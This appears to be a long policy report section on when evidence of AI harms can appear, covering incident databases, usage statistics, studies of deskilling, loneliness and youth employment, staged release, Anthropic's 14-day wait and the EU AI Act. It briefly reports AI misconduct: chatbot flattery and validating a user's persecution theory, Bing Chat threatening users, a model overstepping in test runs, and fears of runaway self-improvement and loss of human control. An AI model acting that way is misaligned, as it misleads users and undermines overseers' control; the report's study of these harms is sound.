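Holding a model back does not prove that it was dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model that November, after smaller versions had been public for months, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have been unnecessary, or the months of partial release may have been an easy way to find out whether it was needed.

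The most widely predicted harm of the period was that AI would decide elections. Dozens of countries voted in 2024, and many people expected large numbers of convincing fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine *Wired* that year. They judged that half had no deceptive purpose (some were satire, and some candidates used AI to translate their own speeches), and that the makers of most of the deceptive ones could have produced similar content cheaply without AI. They concluded that the cost of making misinformation had never limited its supply.

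That is good evidence against a flood of decisive fakes in 2024, but weaker evidence against quieter influence, such as the answers that chatbots give to undecided voters. If those answers shifted the vote by half a percentage point, no poll could separate the effect from ordinary noise, yet the shift could decide a close election. Slow diffusion may also be part of the explanation, since campaigns may not have learned to use the technology yet. But if lag can always explain the absence of a harm, no election result could count against the claim of slow diffusion, so the claim needs to include a date by which the harm should appear.

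### What usage records add

Someone writing an incident report starts with a harm and traces it back to the product. Developers can instead examine a sample of all conversations to find out what share shows signs of trouble.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

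These numbers are far larger than any list of incidents, but they count ChatGPT users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. About 5% of American adults say in surveys that they seriously thought about suicide in the past year. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them, whatever effect it has on them.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.1%, higher than OpenAI's whole estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warned that small changes in method could move the figures a lot. Data from a single week also can't show whether the shares rise as people use the product for longer, as the claim about slow diffusion would predict.

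In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), published by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for *disempowerment*, meaning that a conversation leads people to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. They ran an automated classifier on 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. In some of the worst conversations, Claude confirmed a user's theory of persecution, or wrote messages to a partner that the user sent unchanged.

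If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 77,000 a day. Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and that users tended to rate them more highly than others. These higher ratings help to explain the GPT-4o trial, since people who are asked whether they liked a conversation will often say they liked ones that were bad for them.

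The rise is some of the better evidence for the claim, because we would expect it if people slowly came to rely on a chatbot for judgments they used to make themselves. But Anthropic also changed its models during that year, new kinds of users arrived, and people who rate conversations may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues could not determine which of these was responsible. They also mostly measured the potential for harm, because the records end when the user closes the window.

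### Why counting incidents cannot settle the matter

The number of recorded cases keeps growing. Charlotin's database had 2,184 decisions in October 2026. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Entry numbers in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses from all kinds of AI, have passed 1,600.

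A total like this can rise while the technology gets safer. If the number of filings written with AI grew tenfold and the number with false citations grew fivefold, the risk per filing would halve, yet cases would enter the database faster. Nobody knows whether this has happened, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI. Charlotin also makes clear that the database covers only fake citations that a court discussed. Many entries record a warning rather than a penalty.

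Entries in the AI Incident Database also differ in severity. One covers a worker killed by a robot at a Volkswagen plant and another covers defamation by a search engine's autocomplete, yet each has 27 news reports attached. Neither the number of entries nor the amount of press coverage indicates how much damage was done.

The more serious problem for the claim is that different harms have different chances of getting onto a list at all:

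recorded incidents = actual harms × chance that a harm is recognised and reported

Suppose each year a sudden harm happens 1,000 times and half the cases are reported, while a slow harm happens to 100,000 people and one case in 1,000 is reported. The database will gain 500 entries for the sudden harm and 100 for the slow one. A reader would conclude that the sudden harm is five times as common, when the slow one is a hundred times as common. Correcting the count requires knowing both reporting rates, which nobody has measured for most harms from AI.

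Slow harms are easy to overlook in a count of recorded AI harms, as they were with earlier technologies. The count also leaves out harms that testing prevented, which makes pre-release testing look worse than it is. It therefore can't show which kind of harm dominates, but it can prove that a kind of harm exists, put a lower limit on how often it occurs and help testers decide what to look for next.

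Better counts of slow harms would need people whose job is to look for them. False citations in court filings can be tracked over time, unlike most other slow harms, because opponents have a reason to check them and judges record the result. No one has a similar reason to check whether a trainee accountant can still do a reconciliation by hand.

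## What studies of people using AI over time have found

Researchers have tested how well doctors and schoolchildren who have used AI perform without it. Others have measured loneliness among chatbot users and counted how many young people firms employ. Such studies can find harms that never reach a court or a newspaper, and can show that an expected harm did not happen. They took from a few classroom sessions to several years, and whether a developer could get a study's results before release depends largely on how long the study takes.

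### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

The sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor cite is much narrower than a chatbot, but it shows how a developer's own checks can mislead. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if they get antibiotics early. Epic, which makes software for managing patient records, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. In Epic's own checks, the model's *area under the curve* was between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This means that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis would have a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't about 80% of the time.

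In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's area under the curve was only 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It set off alerts in 18% of all stays yet missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

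Part of the cause was that Epic had measured success using a definition of sepsis based on billing codes, which record what doctors diagnosed and treated. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure was 53% using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, so the model had largely been detecting that doctors were already worried.

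Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, observes that a doctor at the bedside can recognise a score that plainly contradicts the patient's condition. But the tool's poor performance across thousands of patients went unnoticed through years of routine use in hundreds of hospitals, until somebody measured it.

An outside check could have measured it before the tool spread. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly by Google staff, includes "silent shadow trials" among the checks for a product close to release. In such a trial, the system scores real patients but hospital staff don't see the scores. The University of Michigan's hospitals had about 120 stays a day, so a trial of 2,000 stays would have taken a little over two weeks. They would have included about 130 cases of sepsis,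 enough to distinguish 0.63 from 0.76. The checker would also have had to exclude scores from after treatment began, to avoid repeating Epic's mistake.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model to their own patients before using it, which is a reason to test it in each hospital. The model was still as weak on its first day at a hospital as it was years later, so the failure did not develop slowly.

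### Practice with a chatbot, an exam without one

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues tested learning directly in a trial at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). They divided nearly a thousand students into three groups for four maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without any help. One group practised with their notes and textbooks. Another also had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. The last group had a tutoring version of the chatbot, which had the correct solutions, teachers' hints and instructions not to give the answer away.

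Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than the first group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Students with the tutor scored 127% better than the first group in practice and about the same in the exam. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. A survey of satisfied users would therefore have missed the problem, much as OpenAI's user trial missed GPT-4o's flattery.

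The trial covered one school and a small part of one subject, and the exam came straight after practice. It shows that students learned less in those sessions, but not that they fell further behind over the years or lost anything they already knew. GPT-4 also got only about half of the practice problems right. A newer model might harm learning less because its explanations would be correct, or harm it more because students would find it easier to rely on.

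Even so, this is good evidence that an effect on skill can show up without years of use. The harm that would matter most, leaving school unable to do algebra, takes years to develop, but the warning sign appeared within a single session. The comparison with the tutor also shows that the outcome depended on the product's design, and a developer could compare two designs before release.

Short experiments with doctors also give results that a test of the model alone could not. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. In other experiments, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave them wrong suggestions, and training in how AI works did not fully protect them. Researchers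 can plant such mistakes to study their effects without waiting for a real patient to be harmed.

### Doctors who look for polyps

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill from using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel through a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. Several companies sell AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. This AI does image recognition and is not general-purpose, but researchers can measure how often doctors find adenomas without the AI.

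Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI caused the whole fall, then in every 1,000 unassisted examinations, doctors found no adenomas in about 60 patients in whom they would previously have found at least one. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the study for other specialists.

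The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods without a comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. Other changes that winter, including in the mix of patients, could have contributed. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. But Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find, and that 19 doctors are too few to represent the profession. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against blaming AI alone, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

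A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

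| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a true fall of 15 or 20% in the odds of detection would fit both. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment for differences between patients, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. In Norway, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, with a plausible range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise.

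The two studies also measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues tested the Norwegian doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Skill might fade while AI is available and return once doctors have to manage without it. The Norwegian trial also counted only larger polyps. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, so any loss may have been mostly in smaller growths. The AI never helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, which suggests that they weren't relying on it much.

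A third study followed 53 doctors for three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss of skill.

The same problem affects their own less experienced group, the closest parallel to the accounting trainees. These doctors found somewhat more polyps after the AI phase than before, although the difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. They might have improved more if they had never used AI, but researchers would need a second group of trainees who learned without it to find out. Williams and Scurrell expect that handing over a skill does more damage while a person is still learning it than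 once it is secure.

If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials could exaggerate the AI's benefits. Across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of that gap came from doctors who had grown used to AI and did worse on the days without it. Zhou thinks this explanation is hard to support without checking each trial's design.

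Long studies can also be reassuring. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which nearly 106,000 women had their breast scans read either with AI support or by the usual two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers found between screening rounds, which could have been a sign that readers were missing cancers, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). The trial did not test how well the radiologists read scans without AI afterwards.

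### Four weeks of conversation

Cathy Mengying Fang, Auren Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI ran the largest early trial of chatbots and loneliness, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

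The type of chatbot and conversation made little difference on average. The time people spent with the chatbot was a much better predictor. Those who used it more were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and saw less of other people.

This result could mean that heavy use makes people lonely or that lonely people talk to chatbots more, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but participants chose how long to use it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. The Facebook trial in which researchers paid people to leave for four weeks did have a comparison group. To test the effect of heavy chatbot use, researchers could randomly assign half of the participants a low daily limit and the rest no limit.

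The trial also lasted only four weeks, while Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine had reportedly used chatbots for many months. A trial of this size could easily miss a rare, severe reaction, especially in teenagers, whom it did not include.

### Young workers in American payrolls and Danish records

A chatbot that works perfectly can still harm people who never use it, for example if firms give it the work they used to give beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), using records from the American payroll company ADP. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared employment in the most exposed occupations with employment in the rest.

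Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. If young people's employment in exposed jobs had kept pace, it would also have grown by 10%, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. Firms had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines among young workers were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than work on tasks with them.

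That pattern is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused it. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, whose prospects may have suffered for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When the researchers adjusted for education, the fall in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. They also note that this adjustment could remove part of a real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn at college.

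The employment gap for young workers is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, their employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell relative to the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample and by 2.2 points in a large government survey. The smaller figure could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the discrepancy is largest in education, health care and public administration, and that revisions to the survey's weights explain part of it.

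Unlike the American researchers, those in Denmark have data on which workplaces use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, from software developers to teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024 and compared how chatbot users and non-users had fared since ChatGPT's release.

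They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out average changes above 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Users earned more than non-users, but they already had before ChatGPT existed. A study that compared the two groups only in 2024 would have credited chatbots with the difference. (In the United States, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations.)

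About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking what a chatbot had written, compared with 8% at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to have moved to a new occupation.

Young people's employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of jobs at those workplaces. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, their use could explain at most

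0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

of a total fall of about 0.6 points, or less than a quarter of it.

The results differ partly because the Danish records end 18 months earlier, before AI agents became common. That cannot be the whole explanation, because much of the American gap had opened by 2024. The studies also make different comparisons, which matters more. Suppose firms with chatbots cut trainee hiring by 10% because the chatbot does the work, and firms without them make the same cut because they expect to have one soon. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would find the fall because they compare jobs exposed to AI with other jobs, but Humlum and Vestergaard would miss it because they compare firms that have chatbots with firms that don't. Both studies would also get these results if every firm had made the same cut because the pandemic left graduates badly prepared.

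Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots' effects on firms that don't use them are small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. But that steady share could hide a fall among the youngest workers, who hold only about 8% of the jobs. It is therefore still unclear whether AI has reduced young people's employment. The Danish evidence makes it unlikely that chatbots had done so by the end of 2024 simply by replacing beginners at the firms that used them.

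### Which studies could have come before release

| Study | Finding | Time covered | Could a developer have run it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Sepsis model far weaker than in its maker's checks | 10 months of records | Yes, with two or three weeks of hospital data |
| Bastani and colleagues | Better practice, worse exam | Four sessions | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | Little difference between chatbots; heavy users lonelier | Four weeks | Yes, if release could wait |
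| Budzyń and colleagues | Fewer adenomas found without AI | Six months | Yes, in a few clinics, with a long delay |
| Pedersen and colleagues | No loss of skill detected | Over three years | Hardly, except for slow-moving products |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Fewer young people in exposed jobs, cause disputed | Over three years | No |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | No effect on pay or hours | Two years | No |

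Even the shorter trials can take longer than the time available for testing before a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after SecureBio first got access to it, so a four-week trial started that day would not have finished in time. A developer could run the trial on an earlier model instead. That would work if the effect depends mainly on how people use a chatbot, as it seemed to in the Turkish school, where the same GPT-4 did harm in one design and not in the other. It would work less well if the effect depends on abilities only the new model has.

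Developers could not run the last two studies before release, even with more time. A developer could lend a model to 50 firms for two years and count how many trainees they hired, but trainees those firms turned away could find work at the thousands of firms outside the trial. The harm to young workers as a group appears only when most employers hire fewer trainees.

The two clearest findings of harm, the weak sepsis model and the poor exam results, come from the studies that would have been easiest to run before release. Studies of slower harms have produced disputed results or found no effect. The slower harms might be small, but short studies are also easier to do well, because researchers can assign people at random and little else changes in a few weeks. Over several years, patients, graduates and the AI itself all change, so even a large effect would be harder to prove.

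## What safety evidence can exist at each stage, and what the rules require

Some evidence about a model's safety cannot exist until people have depended on the model for years, and by then any harm may be hard to undo. The table divides a model's life into five stages. One of them, *staged release*, means giving access to larger and larger groups of users, with a check at each step.

| Stage | Evidence that can first exist | What cannot exist yet | What people can still change |
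|---|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | Records of how the model behaves in the developer's own work | Customers' behaviour | Everything, including whether to finish the model |
| Pre-release testing | Test scores, results of attempted misuse, replayed conversations, short trials with people | Effects of months of use | The model, its safeguards and whether to release it |
| Staged release | Mistakes and misuse in real work by selected users | Typical users, and harms that depend on scale | The size of the next group, or the whole release at little cost |
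| First months of use | Rates of rare failures, unexpected uses, first signs of dependence | Lasting changes in skills and institutions | The model, if the developer hosts it, and most users' habits |
| Deep integration | Effects on professions, markets and public services | A large group of similar people who don't use AI | The model, but skills, procedures and laws only slowly |

The second column shows the earliest stage at which evidence can exist, which may be long before anyone collects it, as happened with Epic's sepsis model.

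The last two stages depend on the users as well as the model. When OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, the new one goes straight into deep integration at any firm that already depends on the product. The firm doesn't get a few months of light use first to learn how the new model behaves.

### Evidence comes when change is hardest

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the underlying problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't foresee which changes it needs. By the time it is in wide use and they can see its effects, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The accounting firm in the first section could have cancelled its AI subscription in the first year at almost no cost, but it had no reason to until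 its experienced seniors had retired.

Collingridge advised proceeding by trial and error, and keeping the errors small and easy to correct by introducing a technology gradually and choosing designs that people can alter later, rather than forbidding every technology until somebody proves it safe. For example, a hospital that lets AI draft letters in two wards can compare them with the wards that keep the old procedure, and can still go back to it.

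Governments face a related problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves faster than evidence about its effects accumulates. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Cars changed slowly enough for a study of road deaths to remain useful for decades, but a study of AI may describe a model that nobody uses any more. The Turkish school trial used GPT-4, and the Danish employment records end before AI agents became common. Even the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out in February 2026, drew on work published before December 2025 and appeared two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

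Collingridge's account also suggests that knowledge keeps growing as a technology spreads, but knowledge about some harms is easiest to get when the technology has spread only halfway. For example, economists could compare colleges with and without Facebook only until every college had it.

The same will happen with AI in firms. If researchers survey a random sample of firms, of which a share s uses AI, the precision of a comparison between users and non-users depends on s × (1 − s):

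at 50% adoption, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25; at 95% adoption, 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.048

Studies that compare firms with and without AI would need about five times as many firms at 95% adoption as at 50% to measure the same difference equally well. The few firms still without AI would probably also be unusual in other ways. As of late 2026, about a quarter of American firms use AI, so the next few years are probably the best time for such studies.

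### When the developer cannot take a model back

Late evidence is much less useful when a developer has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone can then download the model and run it. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer can't recall such a model, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards and can run it where nobody monitors them.

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. If it had published the weights, it could have released a better version and warned people about the old one, but anyone who preferred the old one could have kept using it. OpenAI would also have known less about the problem, because it can't examine conversations on other people's computers. Publishing weights therefore makes both halves of Collingridge's dilemma worse for the developer.

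Publishing weights does help outside researchers, however. Angell and colleagues could sample 10,000 answers to each harmful request partly because they used open models. Published weights also let researchers repeat a study years later on exactly the same model, which may not be possible if a company controls access and retires its old models. The case for extra caution before publishing weights is strongest for harms that a single user can cause, and weaker for harms like the loss of accounting skills, which withdrawing the model would not reverse.

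### Releasing a model in steps

Staged release puts Collingridge's advice into practice. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, and its developer needs ten cases to notice the pattern and then three days to fix it. If the developer releases it to everyone and people have a billion conversations a day, the first ten cases occur within 15 minutes and about 3,000 more during the repair. If the developer first releases it to a group that has a million conversations a day, the first ten cases take ten days to appear, but only about three more occur during the repair.

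That works only if the first users resemble later ones. Organisations got Mythos Preview early to find and repair flaws in their software, so their experience was a good guide to what the model could do in cybersecurity, but it could reveal almost nothing about how a lonely teenager would use it.

The steps also have to last as long as the harm takes to develop. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company held Mythos back for four months. That is a long time for a company that released three models in ten weeks this autumn, and long enough to repair a lot of software. But it is about a tenth of the time the accounting trainees took to replace their seniors. To catch a similar loss of skill, a developer would have to withhold a model from most firms for years while competitors sold them something similar.

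### What a 14-day wait can reveal

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a delay at an earlier stage, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) adds that safety research may use the model during the wait if Anthropic considers it safe for internal use.

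The wait is mainly a brake, but it also gives staff time to watch the model. Suppose 500 safety researchers each run 200 sessions a day with it, and that software checks every session for serious misbehaviour. In 14 days they would run 1.4 million sessions. If the software found nothing, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such misbehaviour below

3 ÷ 1,400,000 ≈ 2 in a million

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. A fault that common would probably appear on the first day if the researchers gave the model similar work. Anthropic could then retrain the model or shut off access to it, since no customer would depend on it yet.

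But the figure of 2 in a million holds only for the kinds of work in the sample. The sample would contain no capabilities research, because Anthropic puts that off for 14 days. A model might behave well while looking for security flaws and badly while helping to train its successor. Researchers could get some of the missing evidence by replaying old research sessions with the new model, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding sessions.

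The table compares the wait with the time that some of the studies and tests in earlier sections took. It also includes the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Evidence | Time needed | Within 14 days? | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 days | Yes | Yes |
| SecureBio's final report | 18 days | No | Yes |
| Exam results after practice with a chatbot | Four school sessions | Yes, if held close together | Yes |
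| Loneliness among chatbot users | 4 weeks | No | Yes |
| Doctors' results without AI, before and after it arrived | 6 months | No | No |
| Trainees' loss of skill in the hypothetical accounting firm | 3 years | No | No |

Extending the wait before release from 14 days to 90 would allow time for a complete outside assessment and a short trial with people, but it would not show how months of dependence affect users. The longer wait would give more warning of a model that attacks computer systems than of one that slowly makes its users less competent.

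The wait would slow AI progress only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that using it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day version would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of progress, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

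The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that there are six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where humans lose control. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would give people only 84 more days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop instead, whatever its competitors do. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but sees some value in practising with a short one.

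Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It has paused the general release of new frontier models as well, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei told investors and the public that no incident prompted the training delay. During that delay, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times, so some of the benefit came from staff's security work rather than from observing a model.

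### Resilience, approval or better evidence

Since tests before release will always miss something, Narayanan and Kapoor want society to have *resilience*, the ability to cope with the harms that get through. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping models away from dangerous people. Their new laboratory plans to measure specific benefits and harms as AI spreads. Bengio and colleagues' examples of resilience include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats. A hospital that can work on paper for a week, for instance, can keep running during a cyberattack even if nobody foresaw how the attackers would use AI.

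Resilience is little help, however, if people can't recover from the first shock, such as a pathogen that spreads worldwide. It also takes time to build. Organisations had time to repair their software before attackers had a model like Mythos Preview because Anthropic had tested the model and held it back, so resilience in that case depended on a test before release. Slow harms raise a different problem. A profession would be more resilient if some firms kept training people to do the work by hand, but those firms would bear the cost while their competitors shared the benefit.

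Harms that allow no second try are the main argument for requiring approval before release. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the disaster on its tenth, and that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence anyway. A shuttle that failed on 28% of its flights would still have had about a 5% chance of completing nine in a row:

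0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05

In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the US Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), calls for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Including internal deployment matters because a check at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

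An approval system is only as good as the agency that runs it. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement has force only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The scale of the task is easy to estimate. If five developers each released three models in ten weeks, as Anthropic did, the agency would have 15 models to assess. If each assessment took 18 days, as SecureBio's did, then

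15 × 18 ÷ 70 ≈ 4

so the agency would need four full teams for biology alone, and as many for every other subject. That is affordable for a government, but the teams need rare skills that AI companies also pay for.

More staff would not settle the hard cases. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but expects disputes over its decisions, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. Approval may also reassure people more than the tests justify. Even the FDA later announced safety problems with about a third of the new medicines it approved.

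Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of AI rules should be to produce evidence, because companies have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from it. Casper and colleagues set out 15 goals for such rules, including outside risk assessments and incident reports. They find that all seven jurisdictions they examined, including the EU, China and the United States, could do much more.

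When a risk is uncertain, these rules are easier to defend than a ban, because if the risk turns out to be small, society has lost little more than the cost of the reports. But a report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. One of OpenAI's teams saw early signs of trouble in May, and a duty to report them to a regulator would have helped only if the regulator had understood them by July. A duty to report what a company knows can also give the company a reason not to look, so the rules have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

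### European rules

The EU AI Act covers the later stages better than any other law discussed here, but the relevant provisions have hardly begun to apply. They impose heavy duties for *high-risk* systems, which the Act defines by their use, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the supplier to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and assign trained people to oversee it.

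An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow in August 2028.

The duties to monitor systems and report incidents will probably not take effect in practice until December 2027, the same date as the rules that the Omnibus postponed. The duties are in a different chapter from those rules, but they cover only high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the section that defines high-risk systems among the postponed parts.

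Even then, the Act will cover only some of the slow harms. Lending to individuals is on its high-risk list, so each of the ten banks in the earlier example would have to monitor its own system, but none would have to check whether the other nine were rejecting the same people. The accounting firm would have no such duties, because drafting reconciliations is not on the list.

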